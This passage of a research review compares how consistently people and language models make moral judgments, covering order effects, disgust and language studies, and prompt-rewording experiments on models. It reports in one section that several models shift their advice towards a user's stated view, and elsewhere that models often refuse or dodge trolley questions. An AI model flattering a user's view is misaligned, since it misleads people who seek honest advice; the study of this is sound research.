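Mihailov and colleagues tried to remove the emotion by replacing the push with a remotely operated trapdoor. The difference between people's ratings of the two cases still depended on order, but neither case on its own shifted by a statistically significant amount. Mihailov and colleagues count this against the emotional theory.

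This objection is weak because dropping a man through a trapdoor is still upsetting to imagine, and the emotional theory also predicts a smaller effect when the case is less upsetting.

They then replaced the people with teacups. In one case, a toy train is about to break five cups, and someone can divert it towards one cup. In the other, the counterpart to Push, someone can stop a toy truck only by throwing a cup at it. The causal structure is the same as in the trolley cases, so the causal theory predicts the usual asymmetry. When 333 people judged whether the act broke a household rule against breaking teacups, order did not affect their answers. When 311 others judged whether the person should do it, diverting the train became less acceptable after the throwing case (an effect size of 0.45), and throwing a cup became more acceptable after the diverting case (0.27). Neither theory predicts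 both shifts.

The third explanation, pressure to be consistent with one's last answer, fits the teacup results better. By itself, this pressure would shift judgments of Switch and Push towards each other equally. Explaining the asymmetry in the trolley cases requires the further assumption that people hold their judgment of Push more firmly. Retests support this assumption, since people reversed their verdict on Push half as often as on a case that closely resembles Switch. Hardly anyone has firm convictions about teacups, so both judgments can shift. The theory also explains why closely matched cases might produce larger effects, because treating them differently is harder to justify. It doesn't explain why judgments about the household rule did not change.

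Wiegmann and colleagues suggest a variant in which people feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission. Those who reject pushing may therefore think of a reason, such as that one must not kill an innocent person, and that reason would also rule out acting in every later case. People who accept the switch have no comparable rule to apply to the later cases. Wiegmann and colleagues add that emotion might give the rule its force, so the explanations may be compatible.

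An experiment in which some participants read Push without judging it would help to separate these explanations. Lingering emotion and redirected attention should still lower ratings of Switch, while pressure to match an earlier answer should disappear. The difference matters for reasons-responsiveness. A person whose leftover disgust affects her judgment of the next case is not responding to a real consideration, but a person who revises her view of Switch to treat like cases alike is, even if the order of the questions determined which verdict she revised.

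### Whether the effects make moral judgment unreliable

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues in *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008) that these findings undermine the common view that some moral intuitions are justified without support from any other belief. Framing effects show that irrelevant factors often influence such intuitions. Someone who knows this needs a reason to think that the intuition she is relying on is unaffected, so it is no longer justified without further support. He concludes that moral intuitions need confirmation, not that they are all false or worthless.

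Joanna Demaree-Cotton replies in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016) that the argument from framing effects to unreliability depends on how likely framing is to change a judgment. A statistically significant effect may involve only a small share of people, and she argues that most judgments in the experiments would have been the same if the case had been presented the other way. For the parity argument, this would make it easier to defend holding people responsible, but a model would have to match a higher level of consistency.

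Some of the results support Rini's reply. When approval of Switch falls from 94% to 78%, between 16% and 28% of people would have given a different verdict in the other order, so at least 72% would not. Other results are inconclusive. The drop from 70% to 28% in endorsement of the Doctrine of the Double Effect is consistent with order having affected anywhere from 42% to 98% of philosophers. Rini treats the minimum, 42%, as the actual share and infers that most were not affected.

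Even a minority of unstable judgments can seriously weaken an argument that relies on several judgments. If each of three independent judgments has an 84% chance of staying the same when the order changes, the chance that all three stay the same is about 59%.

Wiegmann and colleagues think that a shift in the strength of a moral judgment is not enough to show instability, because moral questions usually ask for a yes or a no. Sinnott-Armstrong treats the fall from 2.9 to 1.5 in Petrinovich and O'Neill's data as evidence for his view, although both averages are on the side of agreement. Wiegmann and colleagues' own experiment meets the stricter test, a change between yes and no, in four of its five cases. They still think it would be hasty to call moral intuitions flawed in general, partly because participants had to judge each case before seeing the next, whereas philosophers can consider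 several together before deciding.

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood distinguish an *updating effect*, which researchers measure while people are still working through the cases, from a genuine ordering effect, which remains after everyone has seen all the cases. Someone who rates Switch after Push has already considered Push and may have learned something from it. Order can also be evidence in itself. For example, we learn something different from a smile followed by a frown than from a frown followed by a smile. They add that perception also shows order effects, and nobody concludes from this that we should stop trusting perception.

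Most of the trolley results are open to the first of these objections. Wiegmann and colleagues did not let participants change earlier ratings, so nobody who approved of the switch could withdraw that approval after reading Push. If people were learning from the cases, the two groups should agree once they have seen the same ones. But philosophers answered the question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect after seeing all the cases, and their answers still differed by 16 points between the groups. Horne and Livengood accept that this result meets their definition of a genuine ordering effect. Learning may therefore explain some of the change in Switch ratings, but it can't easily explain the difference in principles. The comparison with perception shows that the existence of order effects proves little by itself, so the question depends on how large and frequent they are.

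The size of the effect varies so much from case to case that a single verdict on moral intuition would be misleading. Judgments of Push barely moved in any of these experiments, while judgments of Switch moved by 16 to 36 points. Someone could reasonably rely on the first and be wary of the second, but she would know to do so only because psychologists had tested them. Sinnott-Armstrong says moral intuitions need this kind of confirmation.

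## Experiments on disgust, mood, language and other irrelevant circumstances

The order and wording of a question are at least part of the question. Psychologists have also reported that moral judgments shift with circumstances that are not, such as a smell in the room, a comedy clip or the time since a judge last ate. If these effects are real and large, human moral judgment is less consistent than the trolley experiments suggest, and a model needs very little consistency to match it. But some of the best-known effects shrank or vanished when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people, and only the results that replicated can support the parity argument.

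### Disgust

Disgust is the most studied of these influences. Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* that it makes a good test because it can arise without the thought that someone has done wrong, as when we are disgusted by rotting food, whereas anger usually involves that thought. If a disgusting smell makes people condemn shoplifting more harshly, the feeling must be responsible. The usual explanation, which *Scents of right and wrong* applies to odours, is that people sometimes mistake their current feeling for a reaction to whatever they are judging, especially when they haven't noticed its source.

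*Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment* (Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, 2008) reported four experiments, each using a different method to disgust some of the participants. Landy and Goodwin calculated standardised effect sizes of 0.75 for a novelty "fart spray", 0.13 for sitting at a filthy desk, 0.04 for writing about a disgusting personal experience and 0.27 for watching a film scene in which a drug addict searches a filthy toilet. In all but the spray experiment, judgments became harsher only among people who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations. In a pilot study, participants plunged an arm into something gooey, and their judgments became slightly milder, if anything (−0.12).

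Schnall and colleagues suggested that the goo was so obviously disgusting that participants knew where their feeling came from and discounted it. Landy and Goodwin reply that this explanation could be given for almost any failed experiment. Until someone specifies how strong disgust must be before participants discount it, no result could count against the theory.

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, and found an average effect of 0.11. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who condemn an act from 50% to about 54%. They consider this an upper limit, because most of the procedures may provoke disapproval as well as disgust. Viewers of the film may disapprove of the addict, and someone sitting at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter.

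Tastes and smells seemed to be an exception, with an average effect of 0.50. Much of this came from Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011), who gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water and asked them to judge six acts, including a politician taking bribes and a man eating his dead dog. People given the bitter drink judged the acts much more harshly than those given water, with an effect of 1.12. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment eleven times with 1,137 people in total. The effect was 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.26. On a scale from 0 to 100, wrongness ratings averaged 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch.

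People rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, so it worked as intended. In a separate analysis of the individual answers, judgments were about three points harsher after the bitter drink than after water, and the gap was wider among people who had not guessed the purpose of the experiment. But fruit punch had much the same effect. Ghelfi and colleagues think any real effect may come from drinking something with a flavour.

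Other replications also found little or no effect. In an experiment with 43 people, those who washed their hands after the toilet scene judged less harshly than those who did not, with an effect size of 0.85, but a repeat with 126 people found an effect size of −0.02. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* (Johnson, Wortman and colleagues, 2016) tested 1,412 people and found no direct effect of disgust and no stronger effect in people who attend closely to their bodies.

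The newest meta-analysis is weaker evidence against this conclusion than it first appears. Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, report an average effect of 0.40 across 101 studies, but 49 of those studies are correlational. Many of these test whether people who are easily disgusted in general also hold stricter moral views. That link is well supported. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, put the correlation at 0.23, equivalent to an effect size of about 0.47. But a lasting trait may affect a person's judgments in the same way every day, so this correlation doesn't show that a passing smell would change her verdict. Salvo and colleagues also left out unpublished work, where Landy and Goodwin found almost no effect.

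An average effect near zero could also result from opposite shifts that cancel out. In one small set of experiments that Landy and Goodwin describe, subliminal pictures of disgusted faces made easily disgusted people more lenient about killing one person to save several, and made less easily disgusted people harsher. Johnson and colleagues found no such differences between people in much larger samples, though the only traits they tested were sensitivity to bodily states and access to one's mood.

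### How publication bias inflates the human benchmark

*Publication bias* is the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often than studies that don't. It distorts the published results most when the true effect and the experiments are both small. Suppose disgust has a true effect of 0.11 and many researchers test it, each with 30 disgusted people and 30 others. In groups this small, a difference is statistically significant only if it is larger than about 0.52. Chance will produce one that large in the expected direction in about 6% of the experiments. If journals publish only those experiments, every published effect will be larger than about 0.52, which is nearly five times the true effect, even though nobody has made a mistake or cheated.

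Landy and Goodwin calculate that an experiment would need 1,299 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11. Eskine and colleagues had 15 people in the bitter group and 21 in the water group, so almost any significant effect they reported had to be very large.

Landy and Goodwin found two signs of publication bias. The average effect was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, although a gap of that size could still be due to chance. Small published studies also tended to report larger effects than big ones. Small studies are imprecise, so without bias their results should scatter evenly above and below the average. A method called *trim and fill* estimates how many studies are missing from the low side and adds them. Here it added ten, and the average for published studies fell from 0.17 to −0.01.

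This correction is a guess about studies that nobody has seen, and small studies can find larger effects for other reasons, such as using a stronger smell. Replications with methods and analyses registered in advance are better evidence. Each laboratory in the bitter-drink project registered its plans this way, and its results were included in the average whatever they showed.

The bias matters for comparisons with AI because it makes people look less consistent than they are. Suppose a model's ratings shift by 0.5 when a story about a foul smell comes before the question. The model seems steadier than a person if the benchmark is the 0.75 that Schnall and colleagues found, but its shift is more than four times Landy and Goodwin's average of 0.11. A model only reads about the smell, so the closest human comparison is with people who read about, imagined or remembered something disgusting.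 The average effect for them was 0.08.

Research on models may have the same problem, since a prompt that reverses a model's verdict makes a more interesting paper than one that changes nothing. The most striking figures in both literatures are therefore a doubtful basis for comparing them.

### Comedy clips and foreign languages

In *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment*, Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006) showed 79 people either a comedy clip or part of a documentary about a Spanish village. Afterwards, 10 of the 41 who watched the comedy approved of pushing the man in Push, compared with 3 of the 38 who watched the documentary. Judgments of Switch did not differ significantly. Valdesolo and DeSteno proposed that a good mood offset the unpleasant feeling that normally makes people reject pushing. So few people approved in either group that one or two different answers would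 have made the difference in Push statistically non-significant.

Later experiments found effects of emotion but complicated this explanation. *Divergent effects of different positive emotions on moral judgment* (Strohminger, Lewis and Meyer, 2011) compared amusement with *elevation*, the uplifting feeling people get from seeing great kindness. Both are pleasant, but amusement made people more permissive about breaking moral rules and elevation made them less so. *To push or not to push?* (Pastötter and colleagues, 2013) found that the influence of mood also depended on whether the question was about acting or refraining. Because these experiments varied the original rather than repeating it directly, they support the idea that emotion can affect moral judgment but don't show how much a comedy clip changes anyone's verdict on Push.

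The evidence on language is stronger. Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, gave people trolley cases in either their native language or a foreign one they had learned. In the first experiment, 20% of those who read Push in their native language approved of pushing the man, compared with 33% of those who read it in the foreign language. In a second experiment, with 725 native speakers of Spanish or English, the figures were 18% and 44%. Approval of Switch was about 80% in both languages.

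People guessing more because they understand less in a foreign language doesn't explain why approval of Push rose from 18% to 44%. Guessing would push approval towards 50%, but about four fifths of the foreign-language readers would have had to guess to produce that rise. Guessing on that scale would also have cut approval of Switch from about 80% to 56%, and approval of Switch didn't change.

Meta-analyses by Circi and colleagues (2021) and Stankovic and colleagues (2022) also found that people accept more sacrifices for the greater good in a foreign language, although the effect varies among bilinguals. To find out why, Hayakawa and colleagues (2017), in *Thinking More or Feeling Less?*, used sets of dilemmas designed to separate concern for good outcomes from resistance to breaking moral rules. Using a foreign language weakened the resistance but did not strengthen the concern for outcomes.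 On this account, the prohibition on killing has less force for people in a foreign language, but they aren't reasoning more carefully, so it is hard to describe the change in their judgments as a response to a reason.

### Parole hearings and meal breaks

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of each session. This rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after a meal break. The paper suggests that making repeated decisions tires judges, who then default to the easier choice of refusing.

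If "almost to zero" means 5%, the fall corresponds to an effect size of about 2, which is larger than the most famous framing effect in psychology. That is reason enough to look for another explanation. The order of cases within a session was not random, so the ones heard late may have been weaker.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) found that this was likely. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Such prisoners are less likely to get parole at any time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account.

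In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016), Andreas Glöckner raises an objection that would apply even if every prisoner had a lawyer. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average, and unfavourable ones about five. A judge with six minutes left before lunch may therefore postpone a case she expects to grant but still hear one she expects to refuse. The last rulings before a break will then be mostly refusals, even though hunger and tiredness have not changed her view of any case. Glöckner simulated judges who planned ahead in this minimal way and found a decline in favourable rulings similar in size to the real one.

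A simulation can't show that the Israeli judges did this, and some of the decline may still be due to fatigue. But the data can't separate the two explanations, so the fall from 65% to almost zero isn't a reliable measure of how much hunger distorts human judgment.

### Physical force and intention

Some influences on moral judgment replicate very well but don't clearly count as errors. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago and colleagues (2022) tested 27,502 people in 45 countries. They varied whether the agent acted on the victim with the strength of her own body (*personal force*), and whether the victim's death was a means of saving the others or a side effect. The journal accepted the study before they had the results, which removes the usual incentive to find an effect.

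People in Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries all judged sacrificing one person to save others less acceptable when it involved personal force. In Western countries, force made a bigger difference when the death was also intended as a means of saving the others, but the evidence for this was inconclusive elsewhere.

Intention is a poor example of a morally irrelevant factor, since the Doctrine of the Double Effect treats it as decisive. Personal force is harder to classify. Cushman and Greene reported that many people disown its influence once they notice it, but someone could defend it as a sign of how willing the agent is to do violence. Either way, a judge who treats a push differently from a trapdoor is responding to a feature of the act, while a judge who answers differently after a foul smell is responding to something outside the case. Counting both as inconsistency would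 again inflate the human benchmark, this time because of how inconsistency is defined, so the table below includes only circumstances outside the case.

| Circumstance | Original result | Best current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust from smells, dirt, film or memory | Effect sizes of 0.04 to 0.75 (Schnall and colleagues) | 0.11 at most, and possibly zero (Landy and Goodwin) |
| Bitter drink instead of water | 1.12 (Eskine and colleagues) | 0.10, not clearly different from zero (Ghelfi and colleagues) |
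| Comedy clip before Push | Approval of 24% instead of 8% (Valdesolo and DeSteno) | Emotion may matter, but the size is unknown |
| Push in a foreign language | Approval of 33% instead of 20%, and 44% instead of 18% (Costa and colleagues) | A real effect that varies between groups of bilinguals |
| Time since a judge's last break | Favourable rulings fall from 65% to almost zero (Danziger and colleagues) | Unknown, because scheduling could produce most of the fall |

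## Experiments that reword or reorder moral questions put to language models

Researchers have tested language models with changes that range from relabeling the options to reordering the arguments in a conversation. Their experiments used different models, dilemmas and measures, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Few researchers measured a noise floor, the rate at which answers change when the prompt stays the same, but some published enough detail to estimate it roughly.

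### New labels and swapped options

Takemoto (2024) concluded from an experiment that several models share human priorities, such as sparing people over pets. Oh and Demberg checked that experiment by changing one detail of the self-driving-car prompt at a time and counting how often a model then spared a different group. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | New labels, "(A)" and "(B)" | Labels swapped | Descriptions swapped | Least disruptive change |
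|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53 | 65 | 52 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 10 | 78 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 39 | 43 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20 | 37 | 19 | 11 |

Oh and Demberg swapped the labels by putting "Case 2" before the first description and "Case 1" before the second. When they swapped the descriptions, they kept the labels in their usual order. The last column shows the change to the original prompt that affected each model least, such as putting double bars between the parts of the prompt.

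Oh and Demberg do not report rerunning the unchanged prompt, so the last column is the best available guide to noise. Noise is probably no more than about 11% in Llama 3.1 70B and about 6% in Mistral, and new labels changed far more answers than that in both models. In Llama 3 8B, even the mildest change altered 28% of answers, so most of its 36% change rate could be noise.

The two kinds of swap help to identify *position bias*, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in a list or its label. A model that always chose the first description would choose the same description when only the labels changed, but would switch when the descriptions changed places. A model that always chose "Case 1" would switch in both tests. Mistral changed 10% of its answers when only the labels changed and 78% when the descriptions changed places. Oh and Demberg interpret this as a preference for a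 label, but the figures fit a preference for a place in the text much better.

Position bias can also be mistaken for moral values. In about three quarters of Takemoto's dilemmas that varied the size of the groups, "Case 1" happened to spare the larger group. It also tended to spare the old, the fit, the high-status and the male, so a model that usually answered "Case 1" would seem to favour all of these. Llama 2 7B did seem to favour them, but when the labels were changed to "(A)" and "(B)", it chose "(B)" almost every time and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. Oh and Demberg then generated a balanced set of dilemmas, and two versions of another model, OLMo, answered "Case 2" to 99% and 96% of them.

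Llama 3.1 70B chose more consistently when the moral difference between the groups was larger. Oh and Demberg selected dilemmas in which the groups differed in only one of six main respects, and counted a dilemma as unstable if three versions of the prompt did not all produce the same choice. On average, 16% of dilemmas were unstable when the choice was between people and pets, 22% when it was between more and fewer lives, and 70% when it was between men and women. Choosing at random would make 75% unstable. A judge who thinks that sex has no bearing on who should live has no reason to favour either group, so the 70% figure is only a weak criticism of the model.

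When one option killed people and the other killed nobody, Llama 3.1 70B made the right choice 98% of the time with the labels "(A)" and "(B)", but only 79% of the time when "(B)" came first. Moral difficulty can't explain the drop, because the right choice was clear. Oh and Demberg suggest that the drop occurred because out-of-order labels were rare in the model's training data, but they didn't test this.

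### Swapped pairs and consistent rankings

Wasson and colleagues asked whether a model's choices fit any ranking of wrongs. Suppose a model judges cheating at cards worse than breaking a curfew, and breaking a curfew worse than holding a bake sale for a rival team. Its choices are *transitive* if it also judges cheating worse than the bake sale. If it instead judges the bake sale worse than cheating, the three choices form a cycle, and no ranking of the acts fits all three.

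Because a language model assigns probabilities to its answers, Wasson and colleagues needed a rule for when a probability counts as a choice. They used the *weak utility model*, which requires a single ranking such that, in every pair, the language model picks the higher-ranked wrong with a probability of at least 1/2. Suppose it picks cheating over the curfew with probability 0.6, the curfew over the bake sale with 0.7, and cheating over the bake sale with 0.55. The ranking of cheating, curfew, bake sale meets the requirement because all three probabilities are at least 1/2. If the last probability fell by just ten percentage points, to 0.45, the choices would form a cycle and no ranking would meet the requirement.

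The experiment used short descriptions of wrongs against seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical well-being, at six levels of severity. The seven wrongs at each level make 21 pairs, and each of five models judged every pair in both orders. For each model and level, Wasson and colleagues compared the rankings from the two orders, or the lists of cycles if no ranking fitted. Reversing the pairs changed the result in 26 of the 30 comparisons, including 8 in which it changed whether the choices fitted a ranking at all.

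The models differ more than the figure of 26 out of 30 suggests, because one changed choice among 21 is enough to alter a ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets. In five of the six, its choices formed a ranking in both orders, and its more probable answer changed in only 4 of the 105 pairs in those sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices formed a ranking in both orders at two levels of severity, where its answer changed in 17 and 20 of the 21 pairs. At one of these levels, it ranked deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst of the seven wrongs in the first order, and a teenager breaking curfew as the second least bad. With the pairs reversed, it ranked breaking curfew as the worst and running over the squirrel as the least bad.

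These reversals are strong evidence of position bias. If a model mostly picks whichever description is in a certain position, swapping every pair changes most of its choices and reverses the ranking. Random answers would produce two unrelated rankings, or none. Sampling can't be the cause either, since Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly.

The results apply only to models that answer at once, and Wasson and colleagues had to leave out the Claude models because Anthropic doesn't make these probabilities available. Passing the test would also prove little, since a program that always picked the description that comes first alphabetically would have a perfectly transitive ranking that ignores morality. Failing it is more informative, because choices that fit no ranking can't have come from consistently picking the worse of two wrongs.

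### Rewording a trolley question

Changing the question can have a much bigger effect than changing the order of the options. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was more willing to sacrifice one person for several than GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and then reworded the prompt.

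The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name and included the question "Should I pull the lever?" with an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No". One variant reversed the options to "No or Yes". Another described the case in full, and in a third the question was whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Himmelreich ran each version 100 times on each model, and did the same for Push. The table gives the percentage of "Yes" answers.

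| Model and case | Original | "No or Yes" | Case described | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Switch | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Switch | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini, Switch | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3, Switch | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-4o, Push | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Push | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini, Push | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3, Push | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

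With 100 runs, each percentage has a margin of error of at most 10 points, so chance can't explain the largest shifts, which are 69 points or more. Reversing "Yes or No" never changed the share of "Yes" answers by more than 12 points, but it did affect how often the reasoning models refused to answer. On Push, o3 refused 55% of the time with the original prompt and 28% with the reversed one, and most of the additional answers were "No".

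Most of GPT-4o's rise from 14% to 100% "Yes" also reflects a change from not answering to answering, rather than a reversed verdict. On the original Switch prompt, it refused in 21% of runs, discussed the dilemma without giving a clear answer in 48%, and said "No" in only 17%. But some verdicts must have changed too, because fewer than half of the clear answers to the original prompt were "Yes".

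Himmelreich thinks that "Should I" sounds like a request for advice and triggers the model's safety training. Removing the phrase restored clear answers. But describing the case in full also restored them, even with "Should I" still in the prompt, so the phrase can't be enough on its own to prevent clear answers. It may matter only when the prompt names the problem without describing it.

In Push, GPT-4o-mini almost never answered that the user should push the man, but 92% of the time it answered that pushing him was morally permissible. Himmelreich treats the two questions as equivalent, although an act can be permissible without being what one should do. Giving a kidney to a stranger is permissible, for example, but few people think everyone should do it. The two answers are therefore consistent, even if it's odd for a model to answer so often that the push is permissible. The model also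 answered "Yes" to Switch in a version that reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No". This suggests a *yes–no bias*, a tendency to give one of the two words regardless of which act that word endorses, and makes the model's near-unanimous approval of Switch hard to trust.

Himmelreich also found by accident that a model's answers can change between sessions. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o said "Yes" to the original Switch prompt in 30% of 1,000 runs. Nine days later, the same version said "Yes" to the same prompt in 14% of 100 runs, a drop too large to be sampling error. Answers were stable within each session. OpenAI may have changed a safety filter or other software around the model, but Himmelreich had not recorded the data needed to check. Random variation measured in a single session can therefore understate the variation between answers collected weeks apart.

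### Retelling the story and changing the instructions

Users who ask for moral advice usually write a story of several paragraphs. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) used 2,939 such stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote altered versions, and two reviewers checked 100 of them and agreed that all kept the core conflict unchanged. Four other models then assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or answered that there was too little information to judge.

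Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the original stories three times, which measures how much verdicts vary without any edits. For both kinds of edit, each percentage is the share of verdicts that differed from the model's most common verdict on the original story.

| Model | Three unchanged runs did not all agree | Surface edits | "Point of view" edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 |
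| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 |

Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of these edits is largely within the noise. However, the first column overstates the noise to expect in the others, because it counts three runs as disagreeing if even one differs. If a model departs from its usual verdict 3% of the time, three runs will disagree about 9% of the time. GPT-4.1's 3.9% therefore implies a noise rate of between 1% and 3% in the other columns, so the surface edits probably had a small real effect on it. DeepSeek's 8.2% could be mostly noise.

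The other edits clearly had an effect, though its cause is uncertain. One version retold the story in the third person and changed 27% of verdicts. The other kept the first person but removed the forum's slang and ended with "Am I at fault?", which changed 21%. Since the second version kept the narrator's point of view, most of the effect must come from something other than the change in point of view. Without the slang, the models may no longer have imitated the forum's way of judging. The question also changed, since someone can be partly at fault for a quarrel without behaving as badly as the forum's name for such people implies. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also adapted the instructions to each version.

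They also added single sentences meant to influence the verdict. When the narrator mentioned that most people thought he had overreacted, the share of verdicts that put the fault on him alone rose by 4.3 percentage points. When he said that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, it rose by 1.9 points, even though the sentence was meant to lower it. A human reader might react the same way, because other people's opinions are some evidence and a defensive tone can suggest guilt. These shifts are easier to defend as responses to reasons than the shift caused by a new label.

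Some tests changed the instructions but not the story. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 23% of verdicts, and so did moving the instructions into the *system message*, a separate block of text in which developers tell a model how to behave. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call such choices the main source of instability. But they tested them on 100 stories chosen so that each of four verdicts was equally common, whereas more than half of the verdicts on the full set blamed the other party alone. Those verdicts are the most stable, and verdicts that blame everyone or no one are the least. The smaller sample therefore contains more close calls, and its flip rate and noise floor should both be higher than in the full set, which makes the comparison with edits to the stories unfair.

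When the models received only the story, with no instructions, they replied with sympathy and practical advice. Their apparent verdicts differed from the original ones 55% of the time, and the share that put the fault on the narrator alone fell from 38% to 9%. Another model inferred each verdict from the advice, and two human readers agreed on the category for only 66% of a sample of the replies. Much of the 55% may therefore reflect the difficulty of inferring unstated verdicts.

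Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that reasoning before answering did not remove the instability. Four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, changed between 17% and 23% of their verdicts in a larger sample of 1,200 original and altered stories balanced in the same way.

### The order of arguments in a conversation

Tennant and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested newer models in conversations closer to ordinary use. They took 200 dilemmas in which reasonable people could disagree, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face, and simulated 48,000 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. All four models could reason before replying. The simulated user made one point for the act and one against, either together in the first message or in separate messages with the model's reply between them,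 and at the end asked what to do.

Another model rated the final advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). Two people checked a sample of the ratings, and the human and automatic ratings were identical 86% of the time. Tennant and colleagues counted a flip when the advice changed from recommending the act to opposing it, or the reverse.

Reversing the order of the two points flipped 13% to 22% of verdicts, more often in favor of whichever point came last. All four models showed this *recency effect*, but it was statistically significant only when the two points arrived in separate messages.

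Tennant and colleagues did not measure how much the results vary when the same prompt is repeated, because repeating the runs would have cost too much. They note that commercial models can vary even at temperature zero, so some of the flips may be noise in the model or in the automatic ratings. Noise can't explain the recency effect, because it would favour the first point as often as the last. Only the excess of flips towards the last point over flips towards the first is evidence for the effect, so the full 13% to 22% overstates it.

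Small talk about the weather just before the final question left the models' average advice unchanged, so they were not simply responding to the most recent text. When the user added a relevant new constraint, such as having no way to contact anyone before leaving, the advice on everyday dilemmas moved by as much as 0.66 in the direction the constraint supported. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose advice on the AI-agent dilemmas hardly changed when the new fact favoured the act.

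Models may show the recency effect because they are weak at *state tracking*, which means keeping an accurate record of what a text has established so far. Tennant and colleagues briefly mention this explanation, citing work on the limits of transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. It would explain why the effect appears only when the points are in separate messages. But this experiment did not test it, and the conversations were at most five turns long. If the explanation is right, the effect should grow as the conversation gets longer and shrink when the model has to restate both points before it decides.

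The order of the messages may also reflect the user's own view. A user who receives advice and then raises a point against it may be hinting at what she wants to do. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they separately tested the effect of an explicit view. When the user began by saying what she thought she should do, GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models shifted their advice towards it by 2% to 6.5% of the scale on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did not shift significantly, yet it also showed the recency effect. A tendency to please the user may therefore contribute to the recency effect in three of the models, but it probably does not fully explain it.

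Dividing the same points between messages, without changing their order, flipped 10% to 24% of verdicts. This comparison also lacks a noise floor, and the two versions differ in more than layout. When the points are divided, the model gives advice after receiving only one, and that advice becomes part of its later input. If models tended to stay consistent with their earlier answers, as people may do when they judge Switch after Push, the first point should have gained influence, but it lost influence. The order effects in people and models therefore probably have different causes.

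### What experiments on models alone leave open

None of these experiments had people judge the reworded or reordered cases, so none can show that models are less consistent than people. Wasson and colleagues mention that people's moral choices have passed tests of transitivity, but their experiment did not test people on the same pairs in both orders.

Human judgments would also help show whether a change is irrelevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's reviewers confirmed that the altered stories kept the same conflict, but they did not judge who was at fault in each version. If ordinary readers also blamed a narrator less when the story lost its slang, the edit might have changed something that matters, or it might have exposed a weakness that people share with models. Asking those readers whether they stand by the difference would help show which. A model's explanation is a poor substitute, since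 the model can produce a plausible defence of either verdict.

The newest models in these experiments date from early 2026. The order of two options affected GPT-5.2 far less than it affected the older models that Oh and Demberg tested. But GPT-5.2 chose between single sentences about wrongdoing, while the older models compared groups of road users who differed in age, number, sex and several other respects. It would be risky to read a trend into these results, because the difference may come from the model, the task or both.

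## Experiments that give people and models the same cases

Language models can be more or less consistent than people judging the same cases, depending on how the presentation changes. The clearest gap is in yes-or-no questions, where rewording shifted models' answers two to seven times as much as people's. But reversing the order of evidence in criminal cases shifted GPT-5.2's ratings only about a third as much as people's.

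These experiments are the most direct test of the parity argument's third premise, that AI judgments shift to a similar degree and in a similar way to human ones. They are hard to design because the same text can be a different task for a person and a model. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, dilemmas that people had already judged, with the original wording, options and rating scale. When a model replied that as an AI it had no moral preferences, the researchers told it to choose anyway. They also kept the options in their original order and checked for position bias separately. Without that check, position bias could look like a moral difference, and shuffling the options to remove it would have meant giving the models a different questionnaire from the one people answered.

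### "Yes", "no" and doing nothing

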